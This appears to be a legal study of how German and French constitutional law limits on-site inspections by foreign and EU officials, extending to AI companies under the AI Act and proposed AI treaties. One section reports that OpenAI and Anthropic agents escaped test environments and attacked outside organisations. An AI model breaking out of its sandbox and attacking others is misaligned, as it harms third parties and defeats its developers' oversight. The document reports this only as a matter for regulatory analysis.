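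An ICC investigator could thus walk through a German warehouse without a German official if the owner consented, but would have to ask the German authorities for help if the owner refused. The act separates the right to be present from the power to compel, and parliament could draw the same distinction for technical inspectors. Companies would then need to know which visits they could decline.

### Why Article 24 does not cover another state's agency

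International institutions in the sense of Article 24(1) are mainly bodies that states have founded together by treaty. An American or British safety agency is not such an institution. It answers to its own government and applies its own country's law, and Germany has no vote on its budget, staff or rules.

In the Eurocontrol case, the court accepted foreign control over German companies because Germany had joined a common organisation and helped to shape it. If parliament gave an American agency the power to order a company in Munich to open its server room, no German institution could direct or influence the officials giving the order.

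Two governments could create a joint inspectorate by treaty, and Article 24 would probably apply if Germany had real rights in it. Sending a German escort team with the foreign officials, as in chemical inspections, would be simpler, though the team's leader would need a statutory power to give the orders.

### France and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court

France signed the ICC's founding treaty on 18 July 1998, the day after the conference in Rome adopted it. Before France ratified it, President Jacques Chirac and Prime Minister Lionel Jospin asked the Constitutional Council whether it was compatible with the constitution. Article 54 of the constitution allows such requests and bars France from ratifying a treaty the Council finds incompatible until the constitution is amended.

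The Conseil constitutionnel's *Traité portant statut de la Cour pénale internationale*, decision 98-408 DC of 22 January 1999, holds that France may join a permanent international court because the preamble of the 1946 constitution, which is still in force, allows limits on sovereignty that are necessary to organise and defend peace. But France must first amend its constitution if a treaty contradicts it, endangers constitutional rights or impairs the "essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty". French law has no list of these conditions, and the Conseil works them out case by case.

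France's Constitutional Council found three conflicts between the ICC treaty and the French constitution. The treaty made presidents, ministers and members of parliament answerable to the ICC, although the constitution gives them special protection. The treaty could also oblige France to hand over someone whose offence was covered by a French amnesty or was too old to prosecute under French law.

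Only the third conflict matters for inspectors. Article 99(4) of the treaty allows the ICC's prosecutor to carry out some investigations on a state's territory without that state's authorities present. The prosecutor may take witness statements and inspect "a public site or other public place", but cannot use force.

The Council nevertheless held that this power impaired the essential conditions of sovereignty, because the prosecutor could use it without the French judicial authorities present even when they were able to act. The Conseil constitutionnel's English translation, *98-408 DC* (1999), reverses this condition by referring to cases in which the national system *is* unavailable. The French text is clear, and *Commentaire de la décision n° 98-408 DC du 22 janvier 1999*, in Les Cahiers du Conseil constitutionnel, confirms it.

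The Council accepted ICC requests that France would carry out under its own procedures, including requests for searches and seizures. France could refuse some of them, for example to protect national security. The Council also accepted that the prosecutor could act alone if no French authority was available to respond, as after a collapse of the courts. The constitution therefore allowed French officials to search a private office at the ICC's request, but did not allow the prosecutor to visit even a public square alone when French authorities were available.

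In reaching that result, the Council was protecting the state's control over official acts on its territory, not anyone's privacy, so a witness's willingness to talk did not remove the problem. The result looks odd if one considers only the person affected, because a search is far more intrusive than a visit to a public square.

#### The amendment of 1999

The government decided to amend the constitution. The Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi constitutionnelle* (1999), a bill of 11 March 1999, proposed adding one sentence, under which the Republic "may recognise the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court" on the treaty's terms. The sentence became Article 53-2 in July 1999 and dealt with all three conflicts.

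The sentence covers only that court. A treaty that gave other international investigators similar freedom would need its own amendment, unless the Council saw a relevant difference. Amending the French constitution requires both houses to agree, followed by either a referendum or a three-fifths majority of the two houses sitting together. A government that wants a treaty in force quickly will therefore prefer to let French officials accompany the inspectors.

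France kept its own officials in charge even after the amendment. Under Article 627-2 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, the national anti-terrorism prosecutor or an investigating judge in Paris carries out the ICC's requests. The ICC's prosecutor may attend.

Critics can fairly say that the Council was too quick to find a threat to sovereignty, since the power involved no coercion and came from a treaty that France wanted to join. *The Conseil Constitutionnel's Jurisprudence on 'Limitations of Sovereignty'* (2021), a chapter on French foreign relations law, argues that the Council can in effect stop the government from entering into commitments. But the Council cannot stop a constitutional amendment. The 1999 procedure delayed ratification and forced parliament to decide openly, which was reasonable given that foreign investigators would be allowed to work alone.

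The decision's reach beyond criminal justice is less certain. The Council referred to the absence of the competent French *judicial* authorities, and criminal investigation is among a state's central functions. The government could argue that a technical inspector's visit to check a data centre's cooling affects sovereignty less, because it is not part of a criminal investigation. But an inspector would probably want to enter private premises and see confidential records, which the ICC's prosecutor could not do under Article 99(4).

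A company could hardly use the decision to turn inspectors away. The Council reviews treaties before ratification, at the request of the president, the prime minister, the president of either house, 60 deputies or 60 senators. In a priority constitutional question (QPC), a company has to rely on a right or freedom that the constitution guarantees, and national sovereignty as such does not seem to be one. The decision mainly affects which treaty terms French diplomats agree to.

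### Foreign police in pursuit

The Conseil constitutionnel had been less strict about foreign police in 1991. The Schengen states were abolishing checks at their shared borders, and their convention let police officers follow suspects into a neighbouring country. Opposition deputies argued that foreign officers would carry out police work in France without any control by the national authorities. The Council rejected this argument in decision 91-294 DC, *Loi autorisant l'approbation de la convention d'application de l'accord de Schengen* (1991).

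The convention has separate rules for watching a suspect and chasing one. Foreign officers watching a suspect normally need France's prior agreement to cross the border. In urgent cases they may cross without it, but must stop when France tells them to, and after five hours at the latest.

Officers in hot pursuit may cross into France without permission if they could not warn the French authorities in time, or if the French police could not arrive soon enough to take over. They may pursue only escaped prisoners and people caught committing certain serious offences. In France, they may not apprehend anyone or enter homes or places closed to the public. The Council concluded that the power was "neither general nor discretionary" and that France had not transferred its sovereignty.

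Both decisions involve foreign officials acting on French soil without French colleagues. The difference seems to be why the officials act alone. The police officer does so because the suspect is about to get away, while the prosecutor could have chosen to work alone even when French judges were available and willing to help. The 1999 decision leaves room for "particular circumstances", and a chase would presumably qualify.

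The Schengen exception is a poor fit for company inspections. Inspectors can normally notify the French authorities in advance, even if the company gets no warning. The pursuing officers also had to stay out of places closed to the public, as offices and data centres usually are. The Council listed these restrictions together, so it is impossible to tell which of them was indispensable, but the 1991 decision would not support a treaty that dropped nearly all of them.

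Under the same convention, Germany was more generous to its neighbours' police. It let pursuing officers hold a suspect until German police arrived, and it set no limit on the time or distance of the pursuit. Germany therefore does let another state's officials use a little force on its soil, even though they do not belong to an international institution. But this is a brief emergency power that ends when German police take over, so it is a weak precedent for an agency that wants to spend a week searching a company's offices.

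### Regulators who come by agreement

Foreign regulators nevertheless visit companies in Germany and France, usually without the power to compel them. They rely on an arrangement with the national regulator, the company's consent, or both.

#### Audit firms

After the collapse of the energy trader Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to supervise auditors. A firm must register with the board to audit companies listed in the United States, wherever the firm is based. The German software maker SAP and the French drug maker Sanofi have shares traded there, so the board supervises their auditors. It has to inspect these auditors regularly, which means reading the working papers behind their audits.

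For years the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, could not inspect audit firms in Germany or France, because the firms were bound by local secrecy rules and European governments objected to a foreign regulator acting on their territory. It reached an agreement with the German audit regulator in 2012 and with the French one in 2013. Its inspectors now examine the audits they are responsible for jointly with the national regulator, whose powers over the firm come from German or French law. Since 2016 the German regulator has been part of BAFA, which also escorts OPCW inspectors in private industry.

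An EU directive on audits sets the conditions for giving auditors' working papers to foreign regulators. The European Commission must first have found that the foreign regulator meets adequate standards. The papers normally go through the national regulator, and the foreign regulator may use them only to supervise auditors. The national regulator can refuse a request that would harm its country's sovereignty, security or public order. These rules protect companies whose secrets appear in an auditor's files, although those companies are not there to argue their own case.

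The arrangement works partly because the PCAOB has a strong sanction that does not require American officials to force entry to premises in Germany. If a firm refuses to cooperate, the board can bar it from auditing companies listed in the United States.

#### Drug factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects foreign factories that make medicines for the American market. It has no power to enter a plant in Germany or France against the owner's will. But under a US law of 2012, a drug counts as adulterated if its maker delays, limits or refuses an inspection, and the FDA can then block its import. A manufacturer with large American sales will therefore nearly always let the inspectors in.

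An invited visitor does not violate the company's right under Article 13. Although the company consents under pressure, that pressure comes from a foreign market, not from a German authority, so a German court would have little reason to treat the visit as an intrusion by the German state. That would change if German officials themselves threatened to penalize the company for refusing.

The company's consent also cannot replace the state's, because international law does not allow one country's officials to perform official acts in another without that country's permission. Germany and France have tolerated FDA drug inspections, presumably because their own manufacturers profit from access to the American market. This tolerance is a weak legal basis, and either government can withdraw it. In France, it is also in tension with the 1999 decision, though the FDA inspects to decide whether a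 product may be sold in America, not normally to gather evidence for an international criminal trial.

Since 2017 an agreement between the EU and the United States has reduced the need for such visits. By July 2019 the FDA had recognised the drug inspectorates of all the EU member states, so it can use a German or French inspection report instead of sending its own staff. This avoids the constitutional difficulty, but it only works if the two sides apply similar standards and trust each other's inspectors, as drug regulators could after decades of common practice.

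### The French blocking statute

A company in France can break the law by voluntarily helping a foreign agency. Law 68-678 of 26 July 1968, known as the blocking statute, restricts the sharing of business information with foreign authorities. Parliament passed it to shield shipping companies from American investigations and widened it in 1980 to cover business in general.

The French blocking statute contains two prohibitions. Article 1 applies to people who are French or live in France, and to managers and staff of companies with a seat or establishment there. They may not give foreign public authorities economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information if this could harm France's sovereignty, security, essential economic interests or public order. Article 1 *bis* forbids anyone to request, seek or pass on these kinds of information as evidence for foreign judicial or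 administrative proceedings, even if doing so would cause no such harm.

Because Article 1 *bis* covers requests, both a foreign inspector who asks for information and the engineer who answers could commit the offence. The maximum penalty is six months in prison and a fine of 18,000 euros for an individual, or a fine of 90,000 euros for a company. Both articles make an exception for treaties, so a company that gave international inspectors what a ratified treaty entitled them to see would not violate either one.

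Without a treaty, the purpose of the visit matters. Article 1 *bis* may not apply to a foreign agency that only wants to understand how a French laboratory tests its software and has no proceedings in mind. If the agency is deciding whether to fine the laboratory's parent company, the prohibition probably applies. Agencies often do not know at the start whether an inquiry will lead to a penalty, and the company is even less likely to know.

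For decades the French statute had little effect. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* that it did not stop American courts from ordering French companies to produce evidence, and French prosecutors hardly ever enforced it. The best-known conviction dates from 2007, when the Cour de cassation upheld a fine of 10,000 euros against a French lawyer who had sought information for litigation in California. A company that could not obey both an American order and the statute usually risked more by disobeying the American order.

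The government tried to make the statute more credible with a decree in February 2022. Since 1 April 2022, a company that receives a foreign request must report it to the economic security service of the economics ministry (SISSE). The service has one month from receiving a complete file to give its opinion on whether the statute applies. The company can show this opinion to the foreign authority as evidence that the legal obstacle is real, and the two governments can then look for an official channel.

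The procedure can take a month, which is too long during an on-site inspection or when a company has promised an answer within days. The penalties also remain small next to what a large company could lose in the United States, so the reform gives companies little more reason to refuse, though it makes a refusal easier to explain.

Germany has no general blocking statute, but companies there still have to comply with trade secret law, export controls and the EU's data protection regulation. Under Article 48 of that regulation, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, though there may be other legal grounds for a transfer. French companies have to comply with these rules as well as the French blocking statute.

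### Inspectors from Brussels

The European Commission is the main exception to these limits because its decisions bind companies in both countries under the EU treaties. Germany participates in the EU under Article 23 of the Basic Law, and France under a separate title of its constitution. The Commission's competition inspectors can order a company to submit to an inspection, but if the company resists, they depend on national officials for force, and national law may require a judge's approval. The Court of Justice explained what that judge may examine in *Roquette Frères* (2002), after a French starch manufacturer challenged an order that a judge in Lille had granted for a cartel investigation. The judge must check that the Commission's decision is authentic and that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive for its purpose. For this check, the judge can ask the Commission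 to explain its suspicion and the serious grounds for it, what it is looking for and how the company is thought to be involved. If the explanations are insufficient, the judge should ask for more before refusing. But the judge may not demand the evidence in the Commission's file or decide that the inspection is unnecessary, because only the EU's courts can review whether the Commission's decision is lawful. The EU wrote most of these rules into its competition regulation in 2003, so a German or French judge has less to decide than in a purely national case.

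## What officials can already do at AI companies

European Commission officials can enter a company's offices over a suspected cartel. Since August 2026, they have also been able to enter premises under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, to check certain AI systems, which are products that companies build on AI models. The Act does not let them enter premises to check general-purpose models themselves, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

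| What officials want to check | Who supervises it | Can they enter premises? |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | The Commission's AI Office | No |
| A system whose maker also developed the model, with some exceptions | The AI Office | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| A system built into a very large online platform or search engine | The AI Office | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Most other systems | National authorities | Yes, under national law |

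### Models: access without a visit

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from a model's provider, the company that puts the model on the market. Article 92 lets it test the model, and Article 93 lets it ask the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. A provider that does not cooperate risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

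The European Commission's *Article 92*, in the version of 27 July 2026, provides for access, including to source code, "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools". An API is an interface through which one program uses another. The article does not mention premises, and the 2026 amendments did not change any of the three articles.

New procedural rules expanded on what "technical means" can include. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own staff have. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the testers do. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations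 and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

It is hard to defend reading "access to the infrastructure" as a right to enter a data centre. An implementing regulation can only fill in the details of a power that the Act already contains, and Article 92 is about technical access. If the access rules allowed visits, one would also expect them to cover visiting hours and the role of judges, but they don't. A company may still prefer to invite officials in, for example to show them the weights on its own machines instead of sending a copy.

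For an AI company, this remote access can be more intrusive than a search of its offices. The weights may be its most valuable secret, and the Commission needs no judge's approval to demand them. The rules on searching premises offer little protection because nobody enters a room. Germany's Constitutional Court similarly held in a 2008 ruling on secret online searches (BVerfGE 120, 274) that Article 13 does not generally protect a computer against access through a network. It derived a separate right to the confidentiality of computer systems from other parts of the Basic Law. A provider that objects to the Commission's decision must challenge it in the EU courts.

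### Systems: the AI Office can come in

The power to enter comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments whose official text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legislation database. The new powers apply from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* reported that, during the negotiations, the member states added inspection powers comparable to those in competition law.

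Under the new Article 75a, AI Office staff may enter the company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy its data, question employees, and seal rooms and records while the inspection lasts. They must tell the company what the inspection is about and inform the national authority beforehand. If the company resists, the national authority has to help, with the police if necessary.

Under the article, national law determines whether a judge's approval is required. If it is, the AI Office must apply for it, and may do so as a precaution before anyone has refused. As in competition cases after *Roquette Frères*, the judge reviews only whether the planned coercion is arbitrary or excessive, not whether the inspection is necessary.

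Mistral, a Paris company, develops its own models and a chatbot based on them, and the AI Office supervises both. If the AI Office suspects that the chatbot breaks the rules, it can send staff to Mistral's office. If Mistral turns them away, the AI Office would most naturally go to the liberties judge. A German company in the same position could make the staff go to a judge before looking through files it refuses to show them. Competition cases go to the local court in Bonn, but the section on inspection powers in Germany's new AI statute does not designate a court for the AI Office. A dispute about which court is responsible could delay the AI Office on its first visit.

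Article 75a is narrower than competition law in one respect, because it covers only the business premises, land and property "of the operator concerned". It therefore excludes a manager's home, and probably a data centre where the company only rents machines. The AI Office cannot use the more general market surveillance powers to go further, because the recitals (the explanatory passages at the start of the regulation) rule that out.

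If a company refuses an inspection that the AI Office has ordered by decision, the AI Office can fine it and also impose a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income for each day it refuses. For a company that takes in ten billion euros a year, this penalty could reach about 1.4 million euros a day.

At the end of 2026, however, inspectors have few rules to check. The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, until December 2027, or until August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. The rules that already apply are mainly the bans on certain practices and the transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

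#### From a system to its model

An inspection of a chatbot could easily turn up documents about the model it runs on. Article 75a allows the AI Office to use what it collects "only for the purpose of this Regulation", and the regulation covers models too. The AI Office could therefore argue that if it finds a safety report while inspecting a chatbot, it can use the report in a case about the model.

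A company would reply that the AI Office must state the subject of an inspection in advance, and that a visit about a chatbot's labels does not allow it to collect evidence about training. In *Dow Benelux*, a 1989 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not use documents for a purpose other than the one it gave for the inspection, but may open a new inquiry into something it came across by chance. On that approach, the AI Office could use the report as a reason to demand the same document under Article 91, but it could not invent a problem with the chatbot to get into the building.

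### Germany: the Federal Network Agency

For most other systems, the AI Act relies on market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products on sale follow the rules. Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on such checks, requires member states to give these authorities powers that include inspecting without notice and entering any premises a company uses for its business, to find breaches and obtain evidence. Each country may let an authority use a power directly or require the authority to apply to a court first.

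Article 74 of the AI Act also lets authorities carry out some checks remotely and see the data a company used to train and test a high-risk system. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess the system and other tests have not been enough.

Germany gave most of this work to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks. It took up the role on 29 July 2026, when the German implementing statute, the KI-MIG, came into force (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in banking and insurance, and existing product authorities handle AI in goods such as medical devices.

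Section 11 of the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) follows the pattern of the 1971 dry-cleaning ruling. Officials may enter without a judge's approval during usual business hours, and outside those hours only to prevent an acute danger to public safety and order. The section's next sentence names Article 13 of the Basic Law as restricted "to that extent". Unlike the matching clause in the Trade Code, this one could be read to cover ordinary visits too, but the difference matters little because the statute satisfies Article 19's naming requirement on either reading.

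Officials may enter premises to find breaches of the AI Act and to gather evidence of them, so a company could not argue, as the house painter did, that the inspectors were pursuing offences outside their remit. It could still argue that a visit to follow up a particular suspicion amounts to a search.

If a Munich firm sells software that ranks job applicants and runs on another company's model, an inspector can visit, watch a demonstration and ask for test results. If an engineer refuses to open a folder, the inspector cannot search the computer herself. Section 11 gives the agency no search procedure, but section 16 applies the Code of Criminal Procedure to the more serious fine proceedings under the AI Act. Once the agency opens such proceedings, it can ask a local court for a search order, much as a prosecutor would. The agency therefore has to decide whether it is supervising the firm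 or seeking to fine it, and a court may later ask when that changed.

A company can also slow the Federal Network Agency down by lodging an objection. Under the general rules, an objection suspends the agency's order unless the agency declares the order immediately enforceable and gives reasons. The statute makes exceptions to this suspension for decisions by BaFin and for certain radio equipment and medical devices, but not for the Federal Network Agency's own decisions. Companies facing chemical weapons inspectors cannot delay them this way.

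#### Inspections from a desk

The statute lets German authorities carry out unannounced inspections, test products through APIs or other remote access, and bring in outside helpers for technical work. In a position paper on the draft, Microsoft (2026) objected that remote access to a running service could disrupt it or expose unrelated data, and that the draft set no qualifications or security checks for the helpers. It also pointed out that German authorities could demand data hosted in another country, which might conflict with that country's law.

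Microsoft has an obvious interest in weaker powers, but its point about the helpers is fair, because a contractor who sees a company's source code may later work for a competitor. Parliament kept both provisions without adding the safeguards Microsoft wanted, so companies have to rely on the AI Act's general duty of confidentiality.

### France: the authority determines the route

France spread the work over more authorities. Under a plan the government published in September 2025, the consumer protection directorate (DGCCRF) coordinates supervision. The data protection authority (CNIL) supervises many systems that affect individuals, including those used in recruitment, and the broadcasting regulator (Arcom) shares responsibility for matters such as manipulated media. The plan itself does not give anyone a power of entry, which must come from a new statute or the laws under which these authorities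 already work.

Existing laws give inspectors different powers, so a company's position depends on which authority is inspecting. A company may refuse entry to CNIL inspectors checking recruitment software until a liberties judge authorises the visit. DGCCRF inspectors investigating an undisclosed chatbot have powers much like those of competition officials, so they need a judge's authorisation only to search and seize.

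Both routes are compatible with EU law, because Regulation 2019/1020 allows member states to require an authority to go to court. But an office's protection awkwardly depends on which agency the government assigned to a product. A company whose software falls under both agencies could be allowed to refuse entry to one agency's inspectors but not the other's.

### The search at Nvidia

French officials carried out their best-known searches in the industry without relying on the AI Act. In September 2023 the competition authority searched the French premises of a company it suspected of anti-competitive practices in graphics cards, the chips on which developers train most AI models. The authority announced the search on 27 September without naming the company, which the *Wall Street Journal* identified as Nvidia.

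A liberties judge had authorised the search under Article L. 450-4 of the Commercial Code. The authority stressed that a search does not mean that a company has broken the law.

The search grew out of a wider inquiry into cloud computing. In June 2024 the authority published an opinion on competition in generative AI, which raised concerns about the industry's dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software. Reuters reported a few days later that the authority was preparing charges against the company. The authority does not seem to have announced a decision against Nvidia.

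The case is useful mainly as evidence about procedure, because an ordinary French judge authorised a search at Nvidia, one of the most important suppliers in AI, under a statute that parliament wrote with cartels in mind. It is much weaker evidence of how French courts would treat a search for a model's weights or safety tests, since the officials were investigating how Nvidia treated its customers and rivals.

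### The search at X

On 3 February 2026, the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office searched the French offices of X, the social network owned by Elon Musk. The gendarmerie's national cyber unit took part, and Europol, the EU's police agency, assisted.

The prosecutors had opened their investigation in January 2025, after complaints that X's recommendation algorithm was biased. That summer they asked for access to the algorithm. X refused, saying it had a legal right to do so. The prosecutors later widened the case to Grok, the chatbot built into X, after it produced sexual images of real people and posts denying the Holocaust. By then, the suspected offences included complicity in distributing sexual images of children.

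This was a criminal search, so the rules differ from those for regulators. Prosecutors were still running the case without an investigating judge. In such a preliminary inquiry, Article 76 of the Code of Criminal Procedure requires the occupant's written consent or, for offences that carry at least three years in prison, an order from the liberties judge. X probably did not consent, since it denied wrongdoing and called the search politically motivated.

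The prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April 2026. If X itself is never prosecuted, it can ask a liberties judge to annul the search under Article 802-2. The six-month waiting period for this request ended in August 2026, and the one-year deadline is in February 2027.

Europol's role in the search fits the French approach to outsiders. The EU treaties leave coercion to national authorities, so Europol staff could help with the analysis but could not force their way into premises or devices. An international body has therefore already assisted in a search concerning an AI product, with French officials in charge throughout.

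Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned certain AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The AI Office would enforce this ban against Grok, because Grok runs inside a very large platform and the same corporate group develops its model. In a similar case today, the Office's staff could ask to enter the same offices under Article 75a, alongside or instead of the prosecutors. The Office would be looking for a breach of product rules, which is easier to establish than a crime because it does not require showing that anyone at the company acted with intent.

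### Germany: no comparable search

No search of an AI developer by German officials seems to have become public by the end of 2026. In the nearest German case, Berlin's data protection commissioner concluded in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek was unlawfully sending users' data to China and asked it to stop or to withdraw its app from German stores. German data protection authorities may enter business premises, but this power was useless against DeepSeek because it had no office in the EU. When the company did not comply, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google in June as illegal content, so that they would consider removing it.

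The lack of known searches in Germany is weak evidence that German officials are showing restraint. Few developers of large models have their main offices there, and the Federal Network Agency received its powers only in July 2026. Companies that have been searched also often prefer not to disclose it. French authorities announce searches more readily than German authorities do, and both the French competition authority and the Paris prosecutors announced theirs.

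### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The first big test of the Commission's own powers concerns AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

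Both companies had voluntarily given documents to the Commission, but the AI Office thought the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

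Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was only assessing the two companies' replies. It also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU.

Under the July rules, the Commission can use Articles 91 to 93 before it opens proceedings. Opening them therefore adds no new way of gathering evidence and would not send officials to a company's premises. It starts the procedure that can end in a fine. The Commission would have to send the company its preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to answer in writing and let it see the file.

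#### Does the Act cover a test that went wrong?

Constantin reported in October that lawyers disagree about this (*'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so the companies can argue that the Act did not apply.

Stanciuc reports that the people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support. It requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before the launch were exempt.

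The Commission's position is strongest for a model that was already on sale when the company tested it, because the Act's exemption covers only what happens before launch. Its position is weaker for an unreleased model. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that attacks a real company is certainly operating outside the laboratory. But the Act defines such testing as something a company does on purpose to gather data, and an accident does not fit that definition well.

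Article 55 covers models, and the Commission cannot enter premises to investigate models. It could try to use Article 75a by treating an agent, a model equipped with tools, as a system. For that to work, the company must have broken a rule on systems, and the rules most likely to fit, those for high-risk systems, do not apply yet. The Commission will therefore probably have to investigate the escapes without an inspection.

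#### Evidence on American servers

Much of the evidence, such as the agents' activity logs and staff messages about them, is probably on servers in the United States. The Commission can still request it, because a company that offers a model in the EU must answer a request under Article 91 wherever it keeps its files. A provider from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there whom the Commission can contact. American law restricts the disclosure of customers' messages to foreign governments, but these restrictions mostly do not apply to logs of a company's own tests.

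The Commission can also test the model from Brussels through an API. These tests show what the model can do now, but they cannot establish what an agent did on a particular day in July or when the staff noticed.

A company's European office would help the AI Office only in a case about a system. Staff could then enter it and examine data "irrespective of the medium" of storage. Unlike the French tax procedure code, Article 75a does not expressly extend this to everything that employees can open from their desks, but the AI Office would probably claim this power anyway. A company would have at least one European precedent for objecting, because the Munich prosecutors had to give back the files they had downloaded from Belgium. The AI Office cannot send inspectors to San Francisco, because Article 75a covers only premises in the EU.

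If a company withholds evidence, the Commission's main leverage is access to the European market. It can fine the company and, under Article 93, ask it to restrict or withdraw the model. The July rules also let the Commission order interim measures before proceedings open, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. A company could challenge this rule, because the Act authorised the Commission to settle the details of its proceedings but did not clearly allow it to give itself a new power.

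The threat of a fine works less well against a company that has already deleted evidence. A search protects evidence because officials arrive without warning, while a written request tells the company what they want. The AI Office can order a company to keep its data in a case about a system, but Articles 91 to 93 contain no such power for models. The Commission therefore has to trust that OpenAI and Anthropic preserved their logs. They plausibly did, since both disclosed the incidents themselves and face other inquiries.

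If an agent broke into a French or German company's computers, prosecutors could also investigate the intrusion as a crime, search local offices with a judge's order and ask the American authorities for evidence under their countries' legal assistance treaties with the United States. They would struggle to prove a crime, because hacking offences generally require intent and neither company seems to have wanted its agents to escape. The Commission does not have to prove intent to show that a company assessed its risks badly, but it has no comparable treaty for obtaining evidence from the United States in AI Act cases.

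## A treaty inspection of an AI company, worked through

No treaty yet sends international inspectors to AI companies, but several papers from 2025 and 2026 propose one and describe in some detail what the inspectors would do inside.

### What the proposals ask of inspectors

The fullest text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building AI that far surpasses people. It limits the computing a developer may use to train a model, which it measures in arithmetic operations. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². Inspectors would have several jobs:

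- They would check chips against a register. States would have 120 days to list every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with serial numbers where available. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- They would read the training code and data before a run that needs approval. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing.
- They would watch how companies use their chips, through cameras, power measurements and devices on the chips themselves. Some of these devices could switch chips off remotely.
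- They would interview researchers, and auditors would work permanently inside selected organisations.

If "credible information" points to a secret project, the state concerned would have to give inspectors access to the suspected site within 24 hours.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects inspectors to install their own cameras in data centres, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking new buildings for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers physical inspections feasible now but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring, which explains the interest in monitoring devices. The most cautious proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would limit inspections to the largest clusters. To learn few trade secrets,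 inspectors might check only randomly chosen racks for tampering with remote monitoring equipment.

Of the proposals, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) comes closest to discussing search law. Its catalogue of 28 ways to check limits on research includes international search warrants, perhaps approved by an international judge whom the inspected country has accepted. Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for inspections that a state cannot refuse, but the convention lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches. The 2025 draft treaty mentions American property law. None of the proposals appears to examine German or French search law.

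The draft treaty would also let outside inspectors block a training run by withholding approval, and let the treaty's technical body order a run to pause. Germany could transfer such powers only under Article 24 of the Basic Law, and only if it had a real say in the organisation. The draft's governing council starts with only the United States and China, so Germany could hardly accept these clauses as they stand. France would probably have to amend its constitution, as it did for the International Criminal Court. Both countries could avoid most of this difficulty if national officials gave the orders.

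### An invented treaty and two sites

The treaty, sites and implementing acts in this example are invented, but the constitutional rules are real.

Under the invented treaty, Germany and France must declare large data centres and companies that train large models, and must ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors may visit declared places at 48 hours' notice. If another state suspects a forbidden run, inspectors may ask for access within 24 hours to any place. A national escort team gives all the orders, and a state need not grant access that its constitutional rules on searches forbid.

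The invented German act copies the chemical weapons act. The French one lets a company refuse entry, and officials can then go to the liberties judge.

The first site is a data centre near Frankfurt. A German company, the host, owns the building and the servers. An American developer, the tenant, rents several thousand chips there and controls them from California. The second site is the Paris office of a French developer, where engineers write training code and can open logs and model weights stored elsewhere.

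### The data centre near Frankfurt

| What happens | Who gives the order | Is a judge needed? | What officials must show | Who can complain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine visit by day | Head of the escort team, if the host hesitates | No | The site is declared and the visit is necessary | The host |
| Challenge inspection by day | Regional court, if officials want to search | Yes, unless the host agrees | Facts suggesting that evidence of a forbidden run is there | The host, and the tenant on narrower grounds |
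| Refusal at the door | Head of the escort team, with police help | Only for a search | The inspection mandate covers the building | The host |
| Visit at night | Head of the escort team | Only for a search | An acute danger, unless people normally work there at night | The host |
| Copying logs or weights | Head of the escort team, if the act allows copying | For any search needed to find the files | The files bear on compliance with the treaty | The host, and the tenant on narrower grounds |
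| Permanent monitoring device | Head of the escort team, under a specific clause | Unclear | Visits alone are not enough | The host |

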